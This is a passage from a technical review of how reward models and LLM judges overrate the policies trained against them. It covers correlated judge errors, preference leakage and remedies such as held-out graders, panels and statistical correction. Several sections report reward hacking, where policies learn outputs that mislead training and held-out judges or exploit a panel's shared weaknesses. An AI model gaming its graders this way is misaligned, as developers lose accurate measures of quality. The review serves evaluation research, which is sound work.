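Combining reward models seemed to help. Thirty volunteers compared FLUX.1 Fill before and after training on the combined rankings. They preferred the trained version in 45% of comparisons and called 40% a tie. The volunteers confirmed the improvement, but Shen and colleagues did not ask them to compare models trained on a single reward model. The evidence for the decline from HPSv2 and the biases behind it still depends on GPT-4's judgement and the researchers' own.

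Training a model on a metric's choices did not always raise the model's score on that metric. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rated FLUX.1 Fill slightly lower after training on CLIPScore's choices than before. Shen and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was not a reliable evaluator for this task.

### A newer grader with inherited data

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 partly because older reward models had learned mostly from images made by outdated generators. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, and learned from about 1.5 million comparisons, some involving real photographs. On a set of 11 image generators, its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. In 2023, ImageReward had matched the human ranking of six generators perfectly. The two tests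 used different generators and raters, but we would expect a reward model's agreement with people to fall as it gets older.

The older reward models had particular trouble distinguishing the top-ranked generators. HPSv2 gave the same score to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, which people had ranked at different positions. In an evaluation with 100 pairs, people also preferred the images selected with HPSv3 to those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time.

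HPSv3 is less independent than its new design suggests, because about 720,000 of its training comparisons, or 47%, come from the datasets behind HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. Ma and colleagues also show that such data shape a grader's preferences. They trained copies of the same model on each of the three older datasets, and each copy was the most accurate of the three on test pairs from its own dataset. On PickScore's test, the copy trained on PickScore's data was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the other two.

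This could explain why HPSv3 scored the HPSv2-trained version of BrushNet above the PickScore-trained one that GPT-4 preferred, although the study did not test the cause. HPSv3 is probably the best of these reward models for comparing image generators trained without any of them. A high HPSv3 score is weaker evidence of quality when the generator was trained on HPSv2, PickScore or ImageReward, because HPSv3's training data includes some of the same people's choices.

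## When a second grader shares the first one's errors

Switching to a different grader for evaluation removes inflation only if the two graders' errors are independent, meaning that knowing which answers one grader overrates gives no clue about which answers the other overrates. In practice, researchers check whether the errors are correlated. This correlation is the ρ of the idealised model, where a value of 0.5 left half the inflation in place.

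A different name, developer or architecture makes a low correlation between two graders' errors more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the multiple-choice questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

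### Judges and their relatives' students

Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a student trained on a related model's answers. To measure it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B and a copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these students against each other on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

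Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score for two models i and j is

½ × [ (WR(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j) / A_j ]

where A_i is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student i, and A_j is the same for student j. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives its own student 60% against GPT-4o's. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, its own judge's figure is a fifth higher than that, and the leakage score is 20%.

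| Pair of models | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In an evenly balanced contest, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins while the other judge gives that student 38%, so a developer could change the winner by changing the judge.

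The leakage score measures disagreement between judges, so the scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 aren't evidence that these two judges are fair. If both gave GPT-4o's student 70% of the wins, the score would be zero whether that student was better or both judges overrated it in the same way. No people rated these answers, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 share preferences, neither is a good check on a policy that has learned those preferences from the other.

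#### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the source of the data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given new prompts | 22.3% |
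| A model from the judge's own series, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a later series than the judge, such as GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the student was not trained on any of the judge's own text. The judge's preferences passed through another model with almost no loss, so a developer who knows only which model wrote the training data could miss the student's connection to the judge. The low leakage score in the last row is not clear evidence of less bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also weaker judges. Noisier verdicts pull win rates towards 50%, which lowers the score even if the bias remains.

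Mixing the judge's data with text from people or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the amount mixed in, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. The training method mattered more. Leakage was 23.6% when the students imitated written answers, 5.2% with DPO on pairs that the judge had labelled, and −2.7% when the students only saw a few of the answers as examples in the prompt. The DPO figure is the most relevant to a training grader, because there the judge chose between answers instead of writing them.

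In 82% of cases, a small classifier could tell from a student's answers which of the three models the student had learned from, even though the judges could not. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, each change cut it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. One model did all the rewriting, which probably made the answers more alike in other ways too, so these drops may overstate the effect of any single feature.

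### Judges that learn another judge's reasoning

Preference leakage concerns a policy that imitates a model related to the judge. A policy can also learn by trial and error what a judge rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether what it learns carries over to other judges. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge whose scores, from 0 to 9, defined quality. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores and used the smaller judges' scores as rewards to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

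Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges were distilled, which here means they first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then practised matching its scores. A few only practised matching the scores. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement, and what happened to the policies it trained.

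| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning without distillation, 4B | 85.1 | Stayed low or collapsed |
| Reasoning without distillation, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low or collapsed |
| Distilled reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Became very high |
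| Distilled reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Became very high |

Almost all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own training judge. But when that judge did not reason, the policy's scores from the gold judge collapsed. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the collapse.

When policies were trained with the distilled judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored well with a third judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The policy achieved these scores by producing outputs that mislead judges, not by writing better answers.

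A developer would have seen large improvements on the training judge, the gold judge and a well-known benchmark. But the training judge had learned from the gold judge, and the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, comes from OpenAI, as does the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Arena-Hard's other standard judge, Gemini 2.5, because its results are easier to reproduce. The 89.6% therefore doesn't show that the same outputs would mislead a judge from another company.

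#### Whether the reasoning carried the errors across

Agreement on ordinary answers cannot explain why only some policies kept scoring well with the gold judge. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only the distilled one led to high gold scores. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but it led to a collapse.

All the small judges had learned from the gold judge's scores, so training on those scores was not enough to make a policy's tricks work on both judges. The natural explanation is that imitating the gold judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so an output that misled the small judge tended to mislead the gold judge too. Without distillation, the small judge had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share.

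Distilled judges may instead resist the easy tricks, so that training continues until the policy finds one that works on almost any judge. The GPT-4.1 result fits this explanation better, because the training judge had not learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning. Policies trained with a judge distilled from very short reasoning did worse with the gold judge than those trained with a judge distilled from medium-length reasoning, and neither did as well as policies whose judge was distilled from the full reasoning. This could be because longer reasoning passes on more of the gold judge's weaknesses, but it could equally be because longer reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. Distilling a judge from another model's reasoning and checking the policies trained with it using GPT-OSS-120B would help to decide between the two explanations.

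### How often models make the same mistakes

These experiments used a handful of judges. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and that another 349 models gave to 12,032 questions. In the first set, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

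Shared origins explained only part of this. In the first set, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. Replacing one of two judges with a better one from another company can therefore make the pair's errors more similar.

Shared mistakes inflate scores when a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a policy on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions both get wrong, the judge accepts 55% + 5% = 60% of the policy's answers, which matches the policy's true accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, it accepts 55% + 9% = 64%. Kim and colleagues found that judges used in this way overrated models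 less accurate than themselves, especially related models. The judges underrated more accurate models because a judge rejects a right answer when its own answer is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

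The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, if two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 41%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.49. The full version uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options instead of only its final choice.

Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the study still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 between a model's similarity to each judge and the scores that judge gave it.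 The evidence is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

Mistakes were also more alike among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models by accuracy and comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

### What a panel's agreement is worth

A panel of judges helps most when their errors are independent. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

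effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between its judges' errors, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the limit is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 test items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

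In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones in the main test, 3.36 on a dataset of general answers and 2.89 on a safety dataset. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes, but a statistical test that treats those votes as 1,000 independent observations will make the result look too certain.

#### Whether agreement could reflect quality

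Judges may agree because they can all identify the better answer, which is why these studies counted errors rather than overall agreement. But the studies counted a judgment as an error when it differed from a human label or an answer key, and those can be wrong too. When the label or key is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same mistake.

Wrong labels can make independent judges appear to share many errors. Suppose nine judges each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no items, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Their measured errors then have a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective judges, the same figure as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. All nine would appear wrong on about 39 items in 1,000, not far from the 51 that the study found. This doesn't show that bad labels caused the study's result. In over half of the unanimous errors, the judges chose "contradiction"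 when the label was different. That could reflect a shared bias or a difference in how the annotators used that label, and we can't distinguish the two from the effective number of judges.

Mistakes in an answer key might also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. On questions where the key is wrong, the best models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with two kinds of grader. Language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper commercial "decision model", and graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The study lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions behind the labels and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot separate them. The correlations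 measured on open-ended tasks therefore probably overstate shared error, by an unknown amount.

### Shared errors on problems with one right answer

Arithmetic problems largely remove this doubt, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on what a judge or annotator thinks of it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3-4B model answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without the answer key, then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

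Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 44% → 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, so training against one judge also made the errors more convincing to the others. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth did not grow, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

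Correlation is only part of the reason the unanimous panel still accepted over half of the wrong answers. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards (the product of the three judges' rates). Shared errors therefore account for much of the panel's weakness at the start. By the end, each judge accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would have been weak even if their errors had been independent.

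Changing families helped to some extent. Wang's measure of depth, which gives the rise in false acceptances as a share of the largest possible rise, is 0.73 for Zhou's training judge, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.17 for Llama. Wang found a similar pattern in his own experiments, where he showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers from training against the smallest Qwen judge barely transferred, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18, while those from training against the two larger ones had depths between 0.07 and 0.36. A judge from another family can therefore remove much of the inflation, but the Gemma result shows that not every other family will.

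The judge also overstated accuracy by much less when the policy made few errors. When Zhou let a Qwen3-4B policy reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the judge overstated it by about 9 percentage points after training, compared with 74 points in the main experiment.

### Panels as training graders

Developers also combine graders during training, hoping that several will be harder for a policy to exploit than one. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with sets of 25 reward models, made by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. Within each set, the reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but they disagreed about answers that one of them had selected as best. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model overrated its choices more than reward models from other runs.

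Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models worked better than using one, but the errors the models shared still shaped the policies. Summarisers wrote too little when rewarded for factual accuracy and too much when rewarded for general quality, and chat assistants fell back on formulaic answers. The researchers also point out that a well-known 2022 experiment may have understated reward hacking, because the reward models it used for training and measurement learned from separate preference data but were built on models with the same pretraining data.

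Zhou found the same limit with judges from three developers. He trained the policy to satisfy the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges together, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in the reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. The policy had learned to exploit weaknesses that the three judges shared, and the fourth judge had them too.

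#### Right answers that every judge rejects

Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The researchers made the judges stricter to stop them from accepting too many guesses. In one setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

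Under one of these strict judges, a Llama model stopped giving the capitals of former states such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. On questions that were not in its training set, it refused to give 98% of the capitals it had known before training. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. Among the 750 training questions, the model had correctly answered only twelve about former-state capitals, but the judge had rejected eleven of those answers.

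Using a panel of judges did not prevent this. When one of four judges from different labs rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When the reward was a majority vote of five judges, the Qwen and Llama policies still refused to give 85% and 95%, respectively, of the former-state capitals they knew. An evaluator that tends to reject the same right answers would hardly detect the loss of these answers, since it would have marked many of them as wrong.

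Errors on single answers had almost no effect on new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. Two graders can therefore make many different mistakes on individual answers and still both inflate a policy's score if they misjudge the same kinds of answer.

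These results come from short factual questions, and the heaviest losses occurred with very strict judges. When Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' wrong rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so the effect may not appear on every task.

### How one model can make different errors

According to Zhou, judges share errors because a judge given a finished answer mostly rates how plausible it seems, and models from different developers rate the same answers as plausible. If so, how a developer uses a judge should matter more than who made it.

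Zhou tested this with the same Qwen3-4B model that had accepted nearly all of its own wrong answers. When told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of them. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The same requirement lowered a Llama judge's acceptance rate to 3.5%. Both versions of the prompt showed the policy's answer, so the improvement came from making the judge commit to an answer first.

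A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. The Qwen model could solve 93% of the problems, so if its solution is independent of the policy's answer, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The same model can therefore be both the training grader and the evaluation grader and make largely different errors in each role.

The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly. On programming tasks, where a judge chose the best of 16 programs, committing to its own answer first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the overstatement rose from 59 to 64 points. Essays and medical advice have no single answer for a judge to commit to, and developers most often need a grader for outputs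 like these.

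## Ways to separate, correct and report graders

Some remedies replace the training grader in the evaluation, and others correct its scores afterwards. The cleanest replacement, where possible, is a program that checks the answers without a grader model.

### Tasks with checkable answers

An exact comparison with a stored answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains AI agents to protect the interests of the person they act for, scores the agents' decisions this way and uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge other qualities. Replacing that judge with Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't change decision accuracy, because the judge doesn't score decisions. But the measured rate at which agents leaked information rose by 3.2 percentage points for one model and fell by 3.5 for another. The three models kept the same order on the combined score, though a random ordering would match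 the original one time in six.

Answer keys also allow a fair comparison of the graders used in training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with different graders and tested the resulting models on mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 72.5 with GPT-OSS-20B as the training grader and 70.9 with Qwen3-30B, against 69.0 for an earlier rubric method. Neither grader scored the benchmark tests, so overlap between training and evaluation cannot explain the difference between them.

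The main drawback of checkable tasks is that they often measure a different skill. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals. The models' average scores on 12 standard benchmarks, all but one with checkable answers, rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. This is useful evidence that the training did no general harm, but weak evidence about whether the instructions improved.

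An average can also hide a serious loss. In experiments by Yue and Vance, one policy refused to name almost every capital of a former state, but this didn't show in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. Finding such a gap requires breaking the results down by question type. Yue and Vance also found that a policy can be trained without a judge or labels by rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agree on. This scored as well as training with the answer key, and the policy could still name the capitals.

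### Graders held out from training

For open-ended tasks, a developer can reserve one grader before training starts and use it only to report results. This can be cheap. Chang and colleagues put the cost of grading 7,000 sets of instructions with GPT-5 at about $15.

The researchers' training grader was How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements. It checks outputs for a critical failure, meaning a mistake or omission that would stop the reader from reaching the goal, such as leaving out a compulsory 30-day wait before selling a share in a flat. The score is the percentage of outputs without such a failure. After training, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same outputs. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

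| Policy | How2Judge, the training grader | GPT-5, its teacher | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Average | 11.3 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

The gains persist under outside judges, as Chang and colleagues conclude, but if Gemini's scores are right, How2Judge overstated the average gain by about 40%. GPT-5's average lies between How2Judge's and Gemini's, as we would expect if How2Judge had inherited some of its teacher's errors. The evidence for that is thin, because GPT-5 and Gemini agree on one of the three policies and the graders may simply differ in strictness.

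A check like this should use the same answers for every grader. *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini 3 Flash model for both training and evaluation, and measured a gain of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the gain was 0.023. Some of the difference could be luck rather than inflation, as the researchers point out, because they had generated new answers to the 81 prompts. Both graders gave the trained model an average of 0.795, but Gemini scored the starting model at 0.756 and GPT-5.4-mini scored it at 0.772.

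Commercial graders can be withdrawn. *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, used Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluation judge for its main results. That model was no longer available when the researchers ran further experiments, so they switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rescored every system in each new table, including the starting model. Readers can compare scores within each new table, but not directly with the old ones. A grader with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the developer can keep a copy.

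A held-out grader can still share the training grader's errors. Liu and colleagues found that their policies learned to mislead both the training judge and the judge of a public benchmark, and they warn against relying on any single judge or benchmark.

### Panels from several developers

In the reference panel of Mahmoud and colleagues, a criterion earned credit only when all three judges, each from a different developer, accepted it. Undeserved credit therefore requires all three judges to make a mistake, but a single mistaken rejection removes deserved credit. If each judge accepts 95% of deserving answers and their errors are independent, a unanimous panel accepts only 86% of them, while a majority vote accepts 99%. A panel's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states the voting rule.

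Running a panel throughout training is expensive. Even if each judge checks a whole rubric in one call, 300 test prompts require 900 calls to leading models at every checkpoint. It costs less to use the panel only to screen graders before training. On answers to medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel's majority on 90% of criteria, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% and wrongly passed another 37%. Screening would have ruled out Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it cannot show how reliable a grader will be once a model is trained against it.

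Even a panel misses the errors that its members share and the faults in the rubric they apply.

### Correcting scores with a human sample

People can grade a few hundred answers even when they can't grade thousands. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of answers, people grade a random sample, and the developer uses that sample to estimate the judge's average error:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

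Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, the judge accepts 82% and people accept 70%, a gap of 12 points, so the corrected score is 80 − 12 = 68%. The correction works whatever caused the error, even if every available judge shares it, provided that people grade the trained policy's own answers.

The judge saves fewer human labels than one might hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no grades, the judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

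1 / (1 − c²)

where c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, if the judge wrongly accepts 14% of the answers and wrongly rejects 2%, c is about 0.60 and the limit is 1.57. However many answers the judge scores, its verdicts are worth no more than about 114 human labels on top of the original 200.

A judge can save at most half of the labels when it is right about a model's answers no more often than the model itself is right, which is a realistic assumption for the newest models. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

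Even a judge that agrees with the true grades 90% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 10 points. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, a developer could trust its ranking of two models only if their scores were more than 20 points apart.

#### Reusing one sample for several policies

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, reduce the cost further by using one set of trusted labels for several policies:

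1. A cheap judge scores every policy's answers.
2. A trusted grader labels a small share of one policy's answers.
3. The developer fits a curve that converts the judge's score, together with the length of the answer, into the expected trusted grade.
4. The developer applies the same curve to the other policies.
5. For each of those policies, the trusted grader labels another 50 to 200 answers. If the average difference between its grades and the curve's predictions is clearly not zero, the developer must refit the curve or refrain from reporting an absolute score.

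They tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, as the trusted grader. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of the policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout. Across all the settings they tested, it ordered 94% correctly, a modest improvement on the 91% from the judge's raw scores. The confidence intervals improved much more. The 95% intervals calculated from raw scores never contained GPT-5's average, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

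The final check also flagged a policy that the researchers had told to give unhelpful answers. The curve had overrated this policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model judge itself without such a check.

GPT-5 stood in for people, so the experiment tests the statistics but not whether the corrected scores match human opinion. None of the five policies had trained on the judge, either. An old curve is most likely to fail for a policy that has trained on the judge, so the check in step 5 matters most then. A check with few labels will miss small errors. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 labels is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, which is enough to detect an error of 0.31 but not one of 0.02.

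The fourteenfold saving is compatible with the twofold limit because the two figures measure different things. Dorner and colleagues ask how precisely a developer can estimate one policy's score from labels on that policy's answers. Landesberg and Narayan mostly use labels from one policy to rank five policies, which takes less precision, especially when one of the five is deliberately bad.

When people provide the labels, labeling takes up most of the budget. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for three annotators to label 200 sets of instructions, or $18 per set. At that rate, checking 100 answers from each policy would cost $1,800 per policy.

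### Correcting one metric with the others

MINTADJUST, the method that Pombal and colleagues propose for translation, needs no human ratings. It replaces a compromised metric's scores with a prediction of what that metric would have given if it had played no part in producing the translations. For COMET, which the Tower system used to choose its output, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that never used COMET.
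2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the translations under evaluation with the other metrics.
5. Feed those scores to the model and use its predictions in place of COMET's own scores.

If COMET gives a translation 90 when translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86, the extra four points probably come from the selection.

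MINTADJUST improved only slightly on unadjusted COMET. On the measure of agreement with human ratings described earlier, where 1 is perfect, MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 for Tower against all systems, and COMET scored 0.8277. Against Tower's strongest rivals, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. Pombal and colleagues also tried 18 combinations of input metrics and training systems. The best combination, which used only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, reached 0.866 against all systems. This is promising, but they measured all 18 on the same data, so the best result probably benefited from luck. The adjustment made COMET less accurate when the only input metrics were word-matching ones.

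The method can remove only errors that the other metrics don't share. Most of those metrics are neural and also tend to overrate translations chosen by COMET, which inflates the prediction. The method's advantage is that outsiders can use it, because they don't need a clean version of the suspect system. A model trained only on translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as one trained on Tower's own output without COMET selection. Pombal and colleagues tested only one system and one compromised metric, and nobody has shown that the method works for chatbots.

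### Detecting the end of improvement from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses no grader at all. Their self-internalization gap measures how much a policy's writing still depends on seeing the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy sees 300 prompts with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

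gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative. If it is −0.3, each token is on average about 1.35 times as probable when the policy is given the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy starts to exploit its grader's errors instead of meeting the criteria, the gap should stop moving towards zero.

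In all four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is limited evidence, since any two curves that climb and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing is better evidence, because the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 training steps of each other in every run, while the weak training graders' scores kept rising almost to the end. Still, 100 steps is a wide margin in runs of roughly 450, and the researchers trained only one policy per setting.

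The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't measure how good the policy is. Using it also assumes that the rubric is sound. With the strong training grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Computing the gap requires the policy's token probabilities, which outside evaluators of a closed model may not have.

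### A cross-grader table

When two systems have different training graders, each grader can score both systems. In the earlier example, A's true gain is 1.0 and B's is 1.5, and each grader doubles the gain of the system it trained.

| | Gain of A, trained on grader 1 | Gain of B, trained on grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Grader 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

To measure the inflation, add the two scores that graders gave to their own systems and subtract the two they gave to each other's:

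(2.0 + 3.0) − (1.5 + 1.0) = 2.5

Statisticians call this quantity the interaction. Here it equals the total inflation, 1.0 for A plus 1.5 for B, because each grader scores the other's system correctly.

The interaction does not reveal an error that both graders share. Suppose both also reward a confident tone, which adds 0.4 to A's gain and 0.6 to B's. Grader 1 now gives A 2.4 and B 2.1, and grader 2 gives A 1.4 and B 3.6. The interaction is still 2.5, but the total amount by which the graders inflate their own systems' scores has risen to 3.5. So although a large interaction is a clear warning, the scores can still be wrong when it is small.

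The graders also need a common scale. Suppose neither grader inflated its scores, but grader 2 used units half as large. Grader 1 would give 1.0 and 1.5, grader 2 would give 2.0 and 3.0, and the interaction would still be 0.5. Dividing the products instead of subtracting the sums avoids this. In the original table, (2.0 × 3.0) / (1.5 × 1.0) = 4, the product of the two doublings, and changing either grader's units leaves it at 4. The ratio becomes unstable when a gain is close to zero and, like the difference, misses errors the graders share.

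How2Everything trained all three policies with the same grader, so its results do not form a table of this kind. Training one more policy with Gemini as the judge would help separate inflation from a difference in strictness.

### Two objections to holding graders out

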